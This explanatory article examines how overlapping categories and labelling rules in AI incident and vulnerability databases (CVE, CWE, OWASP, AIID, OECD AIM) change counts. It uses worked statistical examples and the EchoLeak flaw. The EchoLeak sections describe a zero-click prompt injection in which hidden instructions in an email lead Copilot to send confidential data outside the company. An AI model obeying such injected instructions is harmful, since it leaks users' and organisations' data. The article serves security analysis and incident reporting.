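# How overlapping categories in AI incident taxonomies distort reporting and priorities

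## What do AI incident taxonomies classify, and how do their categories overlap?

An AI incident taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting the failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the harm they cause. Many exist. Security engineers catalogue software flaws and attackers' methods. Researchers and volunteers collect published accounts of people whom AI systems have hurt, defrauded or misrepresented, and governments have begun to require companies to report the most serious cases. Each group drew up categories for its own work and set its own rule for what counts as one case. The results overlap, so a single failure can have two labels in one collection and no entry in another. This affects statistics because people count AI failures by category, and those counts depend on the categories as well as on the failures.

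### EchoLeak, and six words for it

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams that answers questions using a company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that an outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee. Copilot might later read the email, follow the instructions and send confidential data outside the company, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that the company had no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer.

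The flaw, the method of attack and the theft that never happened are different things, and the classification systems have different words for them.

| Term | Meaning | In the EchoLeak case |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | An event that implicates an AI system in harm; some definitions include near misses | None known |
| AI hazard | In the usage of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident | Copilot's readiness, until May 2025, to obey instructions in a stranger's email |
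| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm and did not | Open to dispute |
| Vulnerability | A specific flaw in a specific product that someone can exploit | The fault that Microsoft fixed |
| Weakness | A general type of flaw that can cause vulnerabilities in many products | Failure to neutralise commands hidden in outside input |
| Technique | A method an attacker uses to reach a goal | Prompt injection: planting instructions in text that an AI model will read |

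Near misses are awkward to classify. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) set a fairly strict test for near misses in the public database, which they help to edit. The AI system must have helped to start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system must have stopped it. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. EchoLeak probably fails this test because no attacker is known to have started such a chain of events.

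*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a looser definition, which covers any event that could have resulted in harm but did not. The researchers' successful demonstration arguably counts under that definition. The paper also notes that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident by July 2025. A year later, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still found a split between most policy definitions, including the OECD's, which require harm that has happened, and broader ones, which also include harm that might have happened.

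Even "exploit" is ambiguous. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes the case in its title as the first real-world exploit of its kind, which seems to mean a working attack on a product in commercial use. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded whether attackers had used the flaw, it entered "none".

### What each system counts

Every total depends on a counting unit, which is what the people who maintain a tracking system record as one case. The unit may be a flaw, an event, a cluster of news articles or a victim.

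The unit in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) programme is the vulnerability. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs the programme, which gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier so that everyone who has to fix it knows they mean the same flaw. Many software vendors, including Microsoft, are CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which can assign identifiers for their own products. Microsoft assigned EchoLeak the identifier CVE-2025-32711. The copy of the record at GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database, gives the consequence in its title, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", but its description begins with the cause, "Ai command injection".

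The same record contains two severity scores. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, which makes it "critical". The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government service that adds labels and scores to CVE records, scored it 7.5, which makes it "high". Microsoft assumed that an attack could reach beyond the vulnerable component and alter some data, while the NVD's analysts assumed neither. A tally of critical AI flaws therefore includes EchoLeak only if it is based on Microsoft's score.

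MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a hierarchical catalogue of weakness types, meant to help developers recognise and avoid recurring mistakes. It lists types of mistake, so anyone who wants numbers for each type has to count the CVE records labelled with it. EchoLeak's label changed from CWE-77 (command injection) to the broader CWE-74 (injection) on 20 February 2026, according to the change history in yack.one's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Older copies of the record still have the old label. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the copy at Spain's national cybersecurity institute, was last changed on 4 August 2025 and lists CWE-77.

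ATLAS, also from MITRE, is a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Security teams use it to plan defences and design tests. Its basic unit is the technique, and each of its case studies breaks one attack down into a sequence of techniques. Prompt injection has its own entry. I found no ATLAS case study of EchoLeak.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit whose volunteers write security guidance, including short ranked lists of risks for developers. Each list is made up of risk categories, and readers have to compare the definitions to place a particular case. vuln.today's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) puts EchoLeak under "Injection" in OWASP's general Top 10. OWASP has a separate list for applications built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. EchoLeak fits at least two entries in the 2025 edition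 of that list, "Prompt Injection" and "Sensitive Information Disclosure".

Public incident databases use the event as their basic unit. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, aims to make repeats of past harm less likely and was modelled partly on the CVE programme. But its founders chose a different unit from CVE's, rejecting "vulnerabilities, threats, hazards" as names for entries because these were "not event-y", according to the AI Incident Database's slides for a May 2026 workshop, *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). Editors give each event one incident ID and attach every report about the event to it, so a later lawsuit or regulator's notice normally adds a report but not an incident. By the end of July 2026, the IDs ran up to 1618 (Atherton,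 *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026).

EchoLeak does not seem to have an incident ID in the AIID. The database holds two news reports on it, the BleepingComputer article and Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025), but neither report's page links to an incident, as the pages of reports on incidents do. EchoLeak is also not among the 62 new IDs that *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) listed for June and July 2025. The editors most likely filed both reports under "issue", their word for alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced that category to clear a backlog of reports that did not meet the incident criteria. One of its examples was a finding that small changes to street signs can fool machine-learning systems, which did not count as an incident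 because nobody had yet exploited the vulnerability. Under the current editors' guide, security demonstrations that led to no harm are likewise presumed not to be incidents.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) automatically extracts events from the news to give policymakers evidence. In practice, each entry is a cluster of articles that software has judged to be about one event, and the software can make mistakes. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot and xAI Grok AI Incidents* (2026) combines a data-theft flaw in the consumer version of Copilot with sexualised images of women and minors produced by Grok, xAI's chatbot. The two stories are unrelated except that both involve AI. AIM counts hazards as well as incidents, and EchoLeak looks like a clear hazard under the definition in OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, but no AIM record of it turned up.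 AIM does have an entry for a similar, later Copilot flaw, OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). The automatic explanation in that entry treats the harm as having happened, although the summary mentions no victim.

Government reporting rules are meant to alert authorities to grave failures in time to act. Their unit is an event that a company has reported to an authority and that meets a legal test, the reporting threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "serious incident" and California's SB 53 uses "critical safety incident", both narrower than "incident" in everyday use. Neither reporting duty applied yet when EchoLeak became public in June 2025, and with no known victim, EchoLeak would probably not have met either threshold.

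One well-publicised flaw has a CVE record, a CWE label that changed after eight months, at least two plausible places on an OWASP list, two stray reports in the AIID and, as far as could be established, nothing in ATLAS's case studies or AIM. These differences could arise without anyone making a mistake, because an unexploited flaw belongs in a register of flaws rather than one of harmful events.

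### Three kinds of overlap

Two categories in one list can fit the same case, either because one contains the other or because the border between them is vague. EchoLeak's weakness labels are an example of containment. MITRE's hierarchy places command injection (CWE-77) under injection (CWE-74), so both labels fit the flaw. When its label changed from CWE-77 to CWE-74 in February 2026, the count of CWE-77 records fell by one and the count of CWE-74 records rose by one, although the flaw had been fixed in May 2025. An analyst who includes lower categories in the totals for higher ones would have seen no change in the CWE-74 total.

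A list can also include a cause and its consequence as separate categories. OWASP's language-model list, for example, has one entry for prompt injection, which is a way into a system, and another for disclosure of sensitive information, which is one possible result. An attack like EchoLeak involves both. Two labellers who agree on every fact can still choose different entries, because one classifies the attack by how it worked and the other by the harm it would have caused.

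The same difficulty affects a taxonomy from the MIT AI Risk Repository, one of several that the AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts. Sidhu and colleagues class it among the taxonomies that sort cases by harm. One of its subdomains is a harm, the compromise of privacy through leaked or inferred information. The next, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", reads more like a cause. One Copilot flaw in the AIID let people open files without leaving a trace in the audit log, and an automatic classifier put it under security (AIID incident 1218). Another Copilot data exposure in the database went under privacy. EchoLeak, a security flaw whose danger was that it leaked private data, could go under either.

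Finally, two systems can record the same event. Enginsight's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a second identifier for EchoLeak, EUVD-2025-18114, from the European Union's vulnerability database. The audit-log flaw appears to be in both of the big public databases, since the description of incident 1218 closely matches OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025). Anyone who merges such collections without first matching the entries will count one case twice. Double counting can also happen within a single collection, when duplicates are missed or when someone counts several labels on one case as separate cases.

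The audit-log flaw and EchoLeak affected the same product and both came to light in the summer of 2025, but only the audit-log flaw has an AIID incident ID. Its entry lists the harmed parties as Microsoft's business customers and organisations that rely on audit logs for compliance. Perhaps the editors reasoned that a log with gaps is already a harm, whether or not anyone misused the gaps. That is defensible, but it shows that whether a flaw is recorded as an incident can depend on how editors define harm, before they choose a category.

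Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicting definitions cause friction because legal duties depend on them, but that multiple taxonomies can be useful together, since one may classify why a system failed and another how the failure affected people. A database can apply both to every case. Problems arise when a single list mixes causes with effects, or when someone adds their counts together.

### One label or several

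Anyone who keeps a list with overlapping categories needs a rule for cases that fit more than one. A single-label rule puts each case in exactly one category, while a multi-label rule allows a case in every category that fits.

One taxonomy in the AI Incident Database has some fields that accept only one answer per incident and others that accept several. The field for whether harm occurred or only nearly occurred accepts one, and its published tallies of 41 for harm, 15 for a near miss and 44 for unclear or unknown add up to 100 incidents. The field for the parties responsible for the AI system accepts up to three names, so the tallies for Google, Amazon, Tesla and the rest add up to the number of mentions, which may well exceed the number of incidents.

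People who publish counts want categories that are "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive", so that no case fits two categories and every case fits at least one. The category totals then sum to the number of cases, and the shares sum to 100 per cent. Readers can compare the sizes of two categories without wondering how many cases are in both. If the list also stays the same from year to year, a rise in one category means there were more cases of that kind, not that labellers changed how they applied a vague definition.

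If each incident can have only one label, the category counts add up to the total number of incidents even when the categories overlap. EchoLeak fits both "Prompt Injection" and "Sensitive Information Disclosure", so whoever classifies it has to pick one, and the other category shows one case fewer. Similarly, adding an "other" category makes any list exhaustive without describing the incidents in that category. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy of AI methods drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Under that taxonomy, most incidents would now be classified as "other".

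They leave open whether a taxonomy's categories can cover every incident without overlapping or becoming too broad to be informative. The MIT taxonomy suggests why this is hard. It has separate subdomains for privacy and security within a broader domain, "Privacy & security". Counting incidents only by domain avoids the question of which subdomain EchoLeak belongs in, but the count then doesn't distinguish a chatbot revealing a customer's address from an attacker breaking into a company's email.

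## How can a labelling rule change a count when the facts stay the same?

An invented example can isolate the effect of a labelling rule. Investigators have looked into 100 incidents with AI assistants and agree on what happened in each one. They have three categories to choose from: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. The first two are familiar from EchoLeak. Excessive agency, also on OWASP's language-model list, means that a system has more power to act than its job requires, like an email assistant that can delete messages when it only needs to read them.

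| What the incident involved | Number of incidents |
|---|---|
| Injection and disclosure | 30 |
| Injection, disclosure and excessive agency | 20 |
| Injection only | 10 |
| Disclosure only | 25 |
| Excessive agency only | 15 |

### Four counts of the same 100 incidents

A multi-label rule would have the investigators count every label that fits, while a single-label rule would require them to rank the categories for incidents that fit several. Suppose one team puts consequences first, ranking disclosure above agency and agency above injection, while another team puts injection first.

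Another option comes from bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, which has the same problem with papers by several authors. *Validation of counting methods in bibliometrics* (2020) defines full counting as giving each author of a paper one credit, and fractional counting as dividing one credit among them. Applied to incidents, full counting counts every label, while fractional counting adds a half to each category for an incident with two labels and a third for an incident with three.

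| Category | Every label (full) | One label, disclosure first | One label, injection first | Fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 60 | 10 | 60 | 31.7 |
| Disclosure | 75 | 75 | 25 | 46.7 |
| Excessive agency | 35 | 15 | 15 | 21.7 |
| Total | 170 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Prompt injection accounts for 10 incidents or 60, depending on the labelling rule. If a database switched from disclosure-first to injection-first labelling at New Year, and the next 100 incidents were exactly like the previous 100, its annual chart would show a sixfold rise in prompt injection and a two-thirds fall in data disclosure.

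All four columns are correct, but they measure different things. The 60 is the number of incidents that involved injection. The 10 is the number that involved injection and neither of the other two problems. Few readers would want that second number, but someone who sees "prompt injection: 10" in a table can't tell that it leaves out incidents with more than one problem. Even percentages are ambiguous under full counting. Disclosure occurred in 75 per cent of incidents but makes up 44 per cent of the labels, and either figure could appear in a pie chart.

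Bibliometricians have mostly favoured fractional counting. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) objects that full counting counts a co-authored paper several times, which gives an unfair advantage to fields where co-authorship is common. By the same logic, full counting favours incident categories that tend to occur together with others. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) also found that most comparisons favour fractional counting, but notes that the two methods arguably measure different things. With fractional counting, better investigation can make a problem look smaller. If investigators discovered that ten of the disclosure-only cases had also begun with an injection, the score for disclosure would fall by five, although just as much data had leaked.

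Published datasets use rules of both kinds. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the AIID, the OECD's AIM and a third public collection, AIAAIC, and had a language model give each incident exactly one of the 24 risk types in the MIT taxonomy. Under their instructions, an attack on an AI system, such as EchoLeak, goes under security, "even where data leaked as a consequence", which is close to the injection-first rule. A separate field for the type of harm accepts every answer that fits. AIAAIC's own harm types are not mutually exclusive either, according to *AI Harmonics* (2025), which used 816 annotations from AIAAIC. One or more experts annotated each incident, so 816 is not the number of incidents.

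A single dataset can also contain both kinds of rule. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes the June 2026 version of the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which puts each of 1,498 incidents in one domain. "Privacy and security" has 112 incidents, or 7 per cent, and "malicious actors" has 567. But the tracker also rates every incident for severity on ten kinds of harm, including privacy. An extortion scheme that used someone's private photographs could be filed under malicious actors and still have a high privacy score. Quoting 112 as the number of AI incidents that harmed privacy or security therefore mistakes a single-label count for a full count.

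### Splitting a category

The list of categories matters as much as the rule. Suppose the investigators keep the same incidents but replace "disclosure" with two categories, 40 leaks of personal data and 35 leaks of company secrets, and no incident involves both. When they count every label, prompt injection would now top a ranked list in the style of OWASP's with 60 incidents, because the 75 disclosure incidents are split between two categories.

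Fractional counting does not prevent this. If both kinds of leak have the same mix of other labels, they score about 24.9 and 21.8, and injection comes first with 31.7. But under the disclosure-first rule, injection stays last with 10, so whether a split changes the ranking also depends on the labelling rule.

Allmendinger and colleagues used real incidents to test the effect of broader and narrower categories. To find out whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of AI harm that later occurred, they compared 1,901 incidents with the companies' filings to the US securities regulator. They called an incident "missed" if no filing, before or after it, mentioned its risk type. Whether a filing counts as mentioning a risk type depends on how broad that type is.

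| Categories used for matching | All incidents missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 risk types | 50% | 98% |
| 7 broad domains | 42% | 58% |
| Any AI harm at all | 26% | 33% |

"Social system harms" are harms to public information, democratic processes and the distribution of power. With 24 types, companies were almost never counted as disclosing these harms. With seven domains, a company that had warned of inaccurate chatbot answers was also counted as warning of damage to the whole information environment, because both belong to the "misinformation" domain. Allmendinger and colleagues chose the narrower types for that reason. Their main finding, that companies disclose social system harms much less often than system failures, holds at every level, but the 98 per cent figure is less robust.

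### Why mistakes inflate rare categories

Every label in the invented example was correct under its rule. Real labellers make mistakes, and these do not simply cancel out.

Two numbers describe how accurate a labeller is for one category. Sensitivity is the share of cases belonging in the category that the labeller puts there. Specificity is the share of cases not belonging there that the labeller keeps out. If p is the true share of cases in the category, then:

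apparent share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

A category's count is the number of correct labels plus the number of false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 incidents, or 2 per cent, belong in a category, a labeller with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 finds 18 of them and wrongly adds 49 of the other 980, or 5 per cent. The category then has 67 incidents, an apparent share of 6.7 per cent, but only 18 of them belong there.

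The same labeller barely changes the share of a common category: one that really makes up 40 per cent of incidents appears to make up 39 per cent. That category is 20 times as common as one with a true share of 2 per cent, but it appears only about six times as common. With these error rates, the labeller overstates the share of any category below a third of all cases and understates the share of any category above a third.

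*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to search 2,977 British police logs for signs that someone involved was vulnerable, and people checked a sample of its labels. Correcting for the model's errors lowered the share of logs with signs of mental ill health from 29.4 to 22.9 per cent, and the share with signs of homelessness from 9.7 to 2.9 per cent. The raw count was about a quarter too high for mental ill health, the more common category, and more than three times the corrected count for homelessness.

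Under a single-label rule, each mistake moves a case from one category to another, and small categories next to large ones are the most exposed. In the MIT tracker, "socioeconomic and environmental harms" had 24 incidents. If labellers misfiled 5 per cent of the 567 "malicious actors" incidents, all into this category, its count would more than double, to 52. This is a hypothetical worst case, since real errors would scatter across categories, but it suggests that a year-on-year jump in a category of 24 may mean little.

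An analyst who knows the two error rates can run the formula backwards. The result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives by solving the equation above for p:

true share = (apparent share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, that is 0.017 divided by 0.85, which gives back the 2 per cent. The answer depends heavily on the specificity. An analyst who thought it was 0.94 rather than 0.95 would get 0.8 per cent, and one who thought it was 0.93 would get a negative number of incidents. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a model to search police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, reports that when about one case in a thousand is real, any specificity short of near perfection produces more false alarms than true cases, and the corrected count becomes meaningless.

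The error rates also have to be measured on cases representative of those being counted. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) points out that a labeller may do worse on widely seen or high-risk material, in which case error rates from a convenient test set will give the wrong correction. For AI incidents, this probably means checking a random sample from the database rather than famous cases that everyone already knows how to classify.

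### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Error rates require someone to know the correct labels, and often nobody does. Researchers then have two labellers work through the same cases separately and measure how often they agree. Simple percentages flatter the labellers when one answer is much more common than the others, since two people who nearly always say "yes" will usually agree whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

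kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The numbers in this worked example come from Allmendinger and colleagues. Two language models each reviewed 94 incidents for which a company had disclosed the risk type, and judged whether the company's text described the kind of harm that had occurred.

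| | Second model: match | Second model: mismatch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model: match | 88 | 1 | 89 |
| First model: mismatch | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 89 | 5 | 94 |

The models agreed on 92 of 94 incidents, or 97.9 per cent. Each answered "match" for 89 of the 94. If they had answered at random at those rates, both would have said "match" in 89.6 per cent of cases and "mismatch" in 0.3 per cent, for a chance agreement of 89.9 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.979 − 0.899) ÷ (1 − 0.899), or 0.79. If matches and mismatches had been equally common, the same 97.9 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.96.

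The models also divided the matches into specific and general ones. Agreement on this three-way choice (specific match, general match or no match) was only 88 per cent, yet kappa was again 0.79, because chance agreement is lower when labellers spread their answers over more categories. A reader who saw only the percentages would think the models had done much worse.

Kappa measures consistency between labellers, and it can be low even when nobody has made a mistake. If one labeller applies the disclosure-first rule to the 100 invented incidents and another applies the injection-first rule, they give the same label to the 50 incidents that fit only one category and different labels to the other 50. Chance agreement is 27 per cent, so kappa is 0.32, which most researchers would regard as poor, even though both labellers know all the facts and have followed their instructions perfectly. If they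 had both used the same rule, kappa would be 1 whichever rule it was, so high agreement cannot show that 60 is a better count of prompt injections than 10.

### Counting across two databases

When two databases share incidents, the principle of inclusion and exclusion gives the number of distinct ones:

distinct incidents = incidents in A + incidents in B − incidents in both

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives totals of 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 in AIM, excluding AIM's hazards. The number of distinct records across the two is between 9,218, if every AIID incident is also in AIM, and 10,678, if none is. This assumes that neither database contains duplicates, which is doubtful for AIM because it clusters news automatically.

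Identifying overlapping records takes judgement. Allmendinger and colleagues first joined records that shared an AIID number or a news article. They then grouped records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and used a model to identify which of them described the same incident. They kept records separate in uncertain cases, reasoning that leaving a duplicate was better than losing an incident through a wrong merge. This is sensible, but it probably makes their total of 9,001 incidents a little too high.

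The overlap can also be used to estimate how many incidents neither database recorded. Ecologists count fish in this way, by marking a catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. The method is called capture-recapture, and its simplest form is:

estimated total = (incidents in A × incidents in B) ÷ incidents in both

Suppose 1,000 AI incidents have occurred (another invented number), of which database A has 400 and database B has 300. B therefore has 30 per cent of all incidents. If B's editors are no more likely to find an incident because A has it, B should also have 30 per cent of A's incidents, so about 120 incidents will be in both. The formula gives 400 × 300 ÷ 120 = 1,000.

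Now suppose both databases draw on the same newspapers, so both include the incidents those newspapers cover and miss the rest. The overlap might then be 200, which would lower the estimate to 600. That estimate leaves out the incidents the newspapers didn't cover.

Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, examined a real case of this problem, in which the US Bureau of Justice Statistics had two lists of people killed by police over eight years. The lists held 5,324 deaths in total, with 1,681 on both, 1,939 on one only and 1,704 on the other only. A basic capture-recapture estimate adds about 1,970 deaths that neither list recorded. The bureau's more detailed version added 2,103, for a total of 7,427. But for one of the lists, 26 states had relied entirely on the media to find cases, and a death that attracted reporters was probably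 more likely to be on the other list too. Lum and Ball adjusted for this using data on killings in five other countries, where researchers had three or more lists and could measure how far the lists depended on each other. Their adjusted total was about 10,000. The adjustment assumes that American lists overlap in the same way as lists from places such as Colombia and Kosovo, so the figure is rough, but 7,427 is fairly clearly too low.

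The AIID and AIM both rely heavily on news coverage, so the same bias is likely. Unmatched duplicates and differences in definition push the estimate up instead, because both make the overlap look too small. When one database excludes an incident by definition, the formula counts it as one the database failed to find. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### The FBI's hierarchy rule

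Crime statistics show how counts change when a multi-label rule replaces a single-label one. From 1930, American police sent the FBI monthly totals for a short list of serious crimes. When several of these crimes occurred in one event, the hierarchy rule required police to report only the most serious. If someone robbed and then murdered a victim, police counted only the murder. Arson later became an exception and was always counted. The National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), which replaced this system, accepts up to ten offences per event.

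Police chiefs worried that the switch would make crime appear to rise, so government statisticians recounted the detailed NIBRS records under the old rule and compared the result with the NIBRS count. Rantala, of the BJS, did this for 1,131 police agencies in *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics* (2000). The FBI's *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics* (2015) made the same comparison with records from 2014, and its *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics, 2019* (2023) used records from 2019.

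| Offence | Change under NIBRS, 1991–96 | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rape | under +1% | under +0.1% | +2.2% |
| Robbery | under +1% | +0.6% | +0.6% |
| Aggravated assault | under +1% | +0.6% | +1.2% |
| Burglary | −0.5% | +1.0% | −2.2% |
| Larceny (theft) | +3.4% | +2.6% | +3.5% |
| Motor vehicle theft | +4.5% | +2.7% | +4.5% |
| All seven | about +2% | +2.1% | +2.4% |

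(The 2019 total is a calculation from the FBI's counts for each offence.)

As expected under a priority rule, murder, at the top of the hierarchy, lost no counts, and the thefts at the bottom lost the most. In 2019, the old rule would have left out 74,434 larcenies and 13,716 vehicle thefts. Burglary counts fell in two of the comparisons because the counting unit had also changed. When thieves broke into several lockers at a storage facility, the old system counted each locker and NIBRS counted one burglary. The 2014 comparison excluded that difference.

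These effects are much smaller than those in the invented AI example, mainly because crimes overlap less. Only 11.6 per cent of the 6.6 million events in the 2019 data involved more than one offence, compared with half of the invented incidents. In 2014, the hierarchy rule affected 1.1 per cent of events, presumably because most combinations included an offence outside the seven it ranked. AI attacks may well be closer to the invented example, since people seldom record a prompt injection as an incident until it has led to something else, such as a leak.

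The change can also be much larger locally than on average. Rantala gives the example of a town with two robberies in a year, one of which accompanied a murder. The old system would count one robbery and NIBRS would count two, an increase of 100 per cent. Many categories of AI incident have few enough entries for a similar jump to occur.

Police did not always apply the rules as written, either. In three of the nine states that Rantala studied, larceny rose by an average of 19.1 per cent under NIBRS. Most of the increase came from burglaries in which police had also recorded a larceny, although the FBI's definition of burglary already includes the theft. Some state laws required the separate entry. Some agencies also ranked larceny above motor vehicle theft in the hierarchy. Rantala treats this as an error, but the FBI's later studies list the two in that order.

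Two counts are harder to compare when they come from different sets of records. Parker (2022), in *Measuring gun violence in police data sources*, compared what police in six states had reported under each system for 2019. NIBRS had 22.3 per cent more aggravated assaults with a firearm, a far larger gap than in the converted data. But the hierarchy rule explained only about 16 per cent of that gap, and Nashville's police department alone accounted for another 20 per cent. Comparing an AI database's totals before and after a change of taxonomy would raise the same problem, because labellers' habits and the incidents themselves may also have changed.

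## How do CVE and CWE rules decide how AI flaws are counted and labelled?

The CVE programme has to decide whether flawed software contains one vulnerability or several, much as the FBI had to decide whether thieves who broke into several lockers had committed one burglary or several. Its decision affects every count of AI vulnerabilities. The programme aims to give each flaw one identifier, but it lets a record have several CWE labels, which determine the types of weakness the vulnerability counts towards.

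### From one report to several CVEs

A security researcher may send a vendor one report that describes several problems. If the vendor is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), it has to decide how many CVE identifiers to assign. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, explain how to make that decision.

The CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) first decides whether the report describes a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. The CNA may not base this decision solely on the product's use of AI. People still dispute whether a prompt injection qualifies as a vulnerability.

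The CNA then considers whether the problems are "independently fixable", meaning that a developer could fix one without fixing the other. If so, they should have separate identifiers. Problems that depend entirely on each other must share an identifier, and so should problems the CNA can't confidently separate.

Suppose a researcher reports three problems with a company's chatbot. The chatbot displays the model's answers without removing hidden scripts, those scripts can steal a user's password, and any user can open other people's chats by changing a number in the web address. The password theft depends on the scripts, so removing them fixes the first two problems. Because the exposed chats need a separate fix, the report results in two CVEs.

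Real cases are often less clear, and the rules let the CNA judge what counts as "independently fixable". If a vendor's first fix is incomplete, the CNA may assign a new identifier to the remaining flaw or reuse the old one. It may also merge or split identifiers later, so the total for a past year can change.

The CVE counting rule has changed. The CVE Program (2016) proposed basing the number of identifiers on whether flaws can be fixed independently, instead of on the type of vulnerability. When counts depend on type, a new set of categories can change the number of cases as well as their labels. Changes to the current rules don't apply to existing records, so a long time series can mix counts made under different rules.

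The year in a CVE identifier can be the year someone disclosed the flaw, published the record or reserved the number. Counting identifiers that begin with "CVE-2026" is therefore not quite the same as counting flaws disclosed in 2026.

### One flawed component in 40 products

AI products often share libraries, models and ways of connecting to other software. If 40 products have the same problem, the number of CVEs depends on why they share it.

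| Situation | CVEs under the rules |
|---|---|
| All 40 contain the same flawed code | 1 |
| The developers made the same mistake in separate code | 40 |
| The CNA can't tell whether the products share the code | 40 |
| All 40 rely on a component that nobody can use safely | 1 |
| All 40 misuse a component that has a safe way of being used | 40 |
| The CNA can't tell whether a safe way exists | 40 |

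The first row would apply to a flaw in a library that lets chatbots run computer code. A vendor that updates the library in its own product doesn't create another vulnerability, and its security notice should cite the library's CVE. This rule suits people who fix software, because they need to know that one update solves the problem. But the count is a poor measure of exposure, because a flaw in one hobbyist's chatbot adds as much to the total as a flaw in a library used by 40 companies.

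The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a pilot in which suppliers could add information about their affected products to the record for a shared component. That would show how far a flaw had spread without changing the number of CVEs.

The last three rows are harder to apply to language models. Suppose 40 email assistants use the same model and all of them obey instructions hidden in messages. If developers could use the model safely, perhaps by preventing it from sending data outside the company, each assistant without that protection would need its own CVE. If there were no safe way to use the model, one CVE would cover them all. The count could therefore be 40 or 1 depending on a technical opinion about the model, even though the assistants behave the same way in both cases.

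How uncertainty affects the count depends on what the CNA is unsure about. It should assign one identifier if it can't tell whether two flaws can be fixed independently, but two if it can't tell whether two products share the flawed code.

### The CWE hierarchy and its AI entries

Every CVE record must give the type or cause of the vulnerability, preferably as one or more CWE labels. The current rules allow a CNA to omit the type until it can determine it.

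According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0 of CWE, released on 28 October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses. They form a hierarchy with four levels, which from most to least abstract are pillars, classes, bases and variants. For example, command injection (CWE-77) is a class, and the more specific operating system command injection (CWE-78) is a base. Eval injection (CWE-95), in which a program runs an attacker's text as code through a function such as "eval", is a variant.

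MITRE asks labellers to choose the most specific CWE entry that describes a flaw's root cause, usually a base or a variant. It marks each entry as allowed, discouraged or prohibited for labelling vulnerabilities. For example, MITRE discourages "Exposure of Sensitive Information" (CWE-200) because it is too broad and often describes the result of a flaw instead of its cause.

MITRE prohibits using entries that only group other entries as labels. One of these is *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, so nobody may label a record simply as an AI weakness. Anyone counting AI vulnerabilities has to identify the AI products some other way.

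MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, an overview published with version 4.20 in April 2026, lists four entries as specific to AI.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Level | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | A recognition system mishandles inputs that someone has altered to fool it | Class | Revised April 2025 |
| CWE-1426 | A product doesn't properly check what a generative AI model produces | Base | Added July 2024 |
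| CWE-1427 | A product builds prompts in a way that stops the model telling outside input from the developer's instructions | Base | Added November 2024 |
| CWE-1434 | A generative model's settings cause too many wrong or unexpected outputs | Base | In the April 2026 list |

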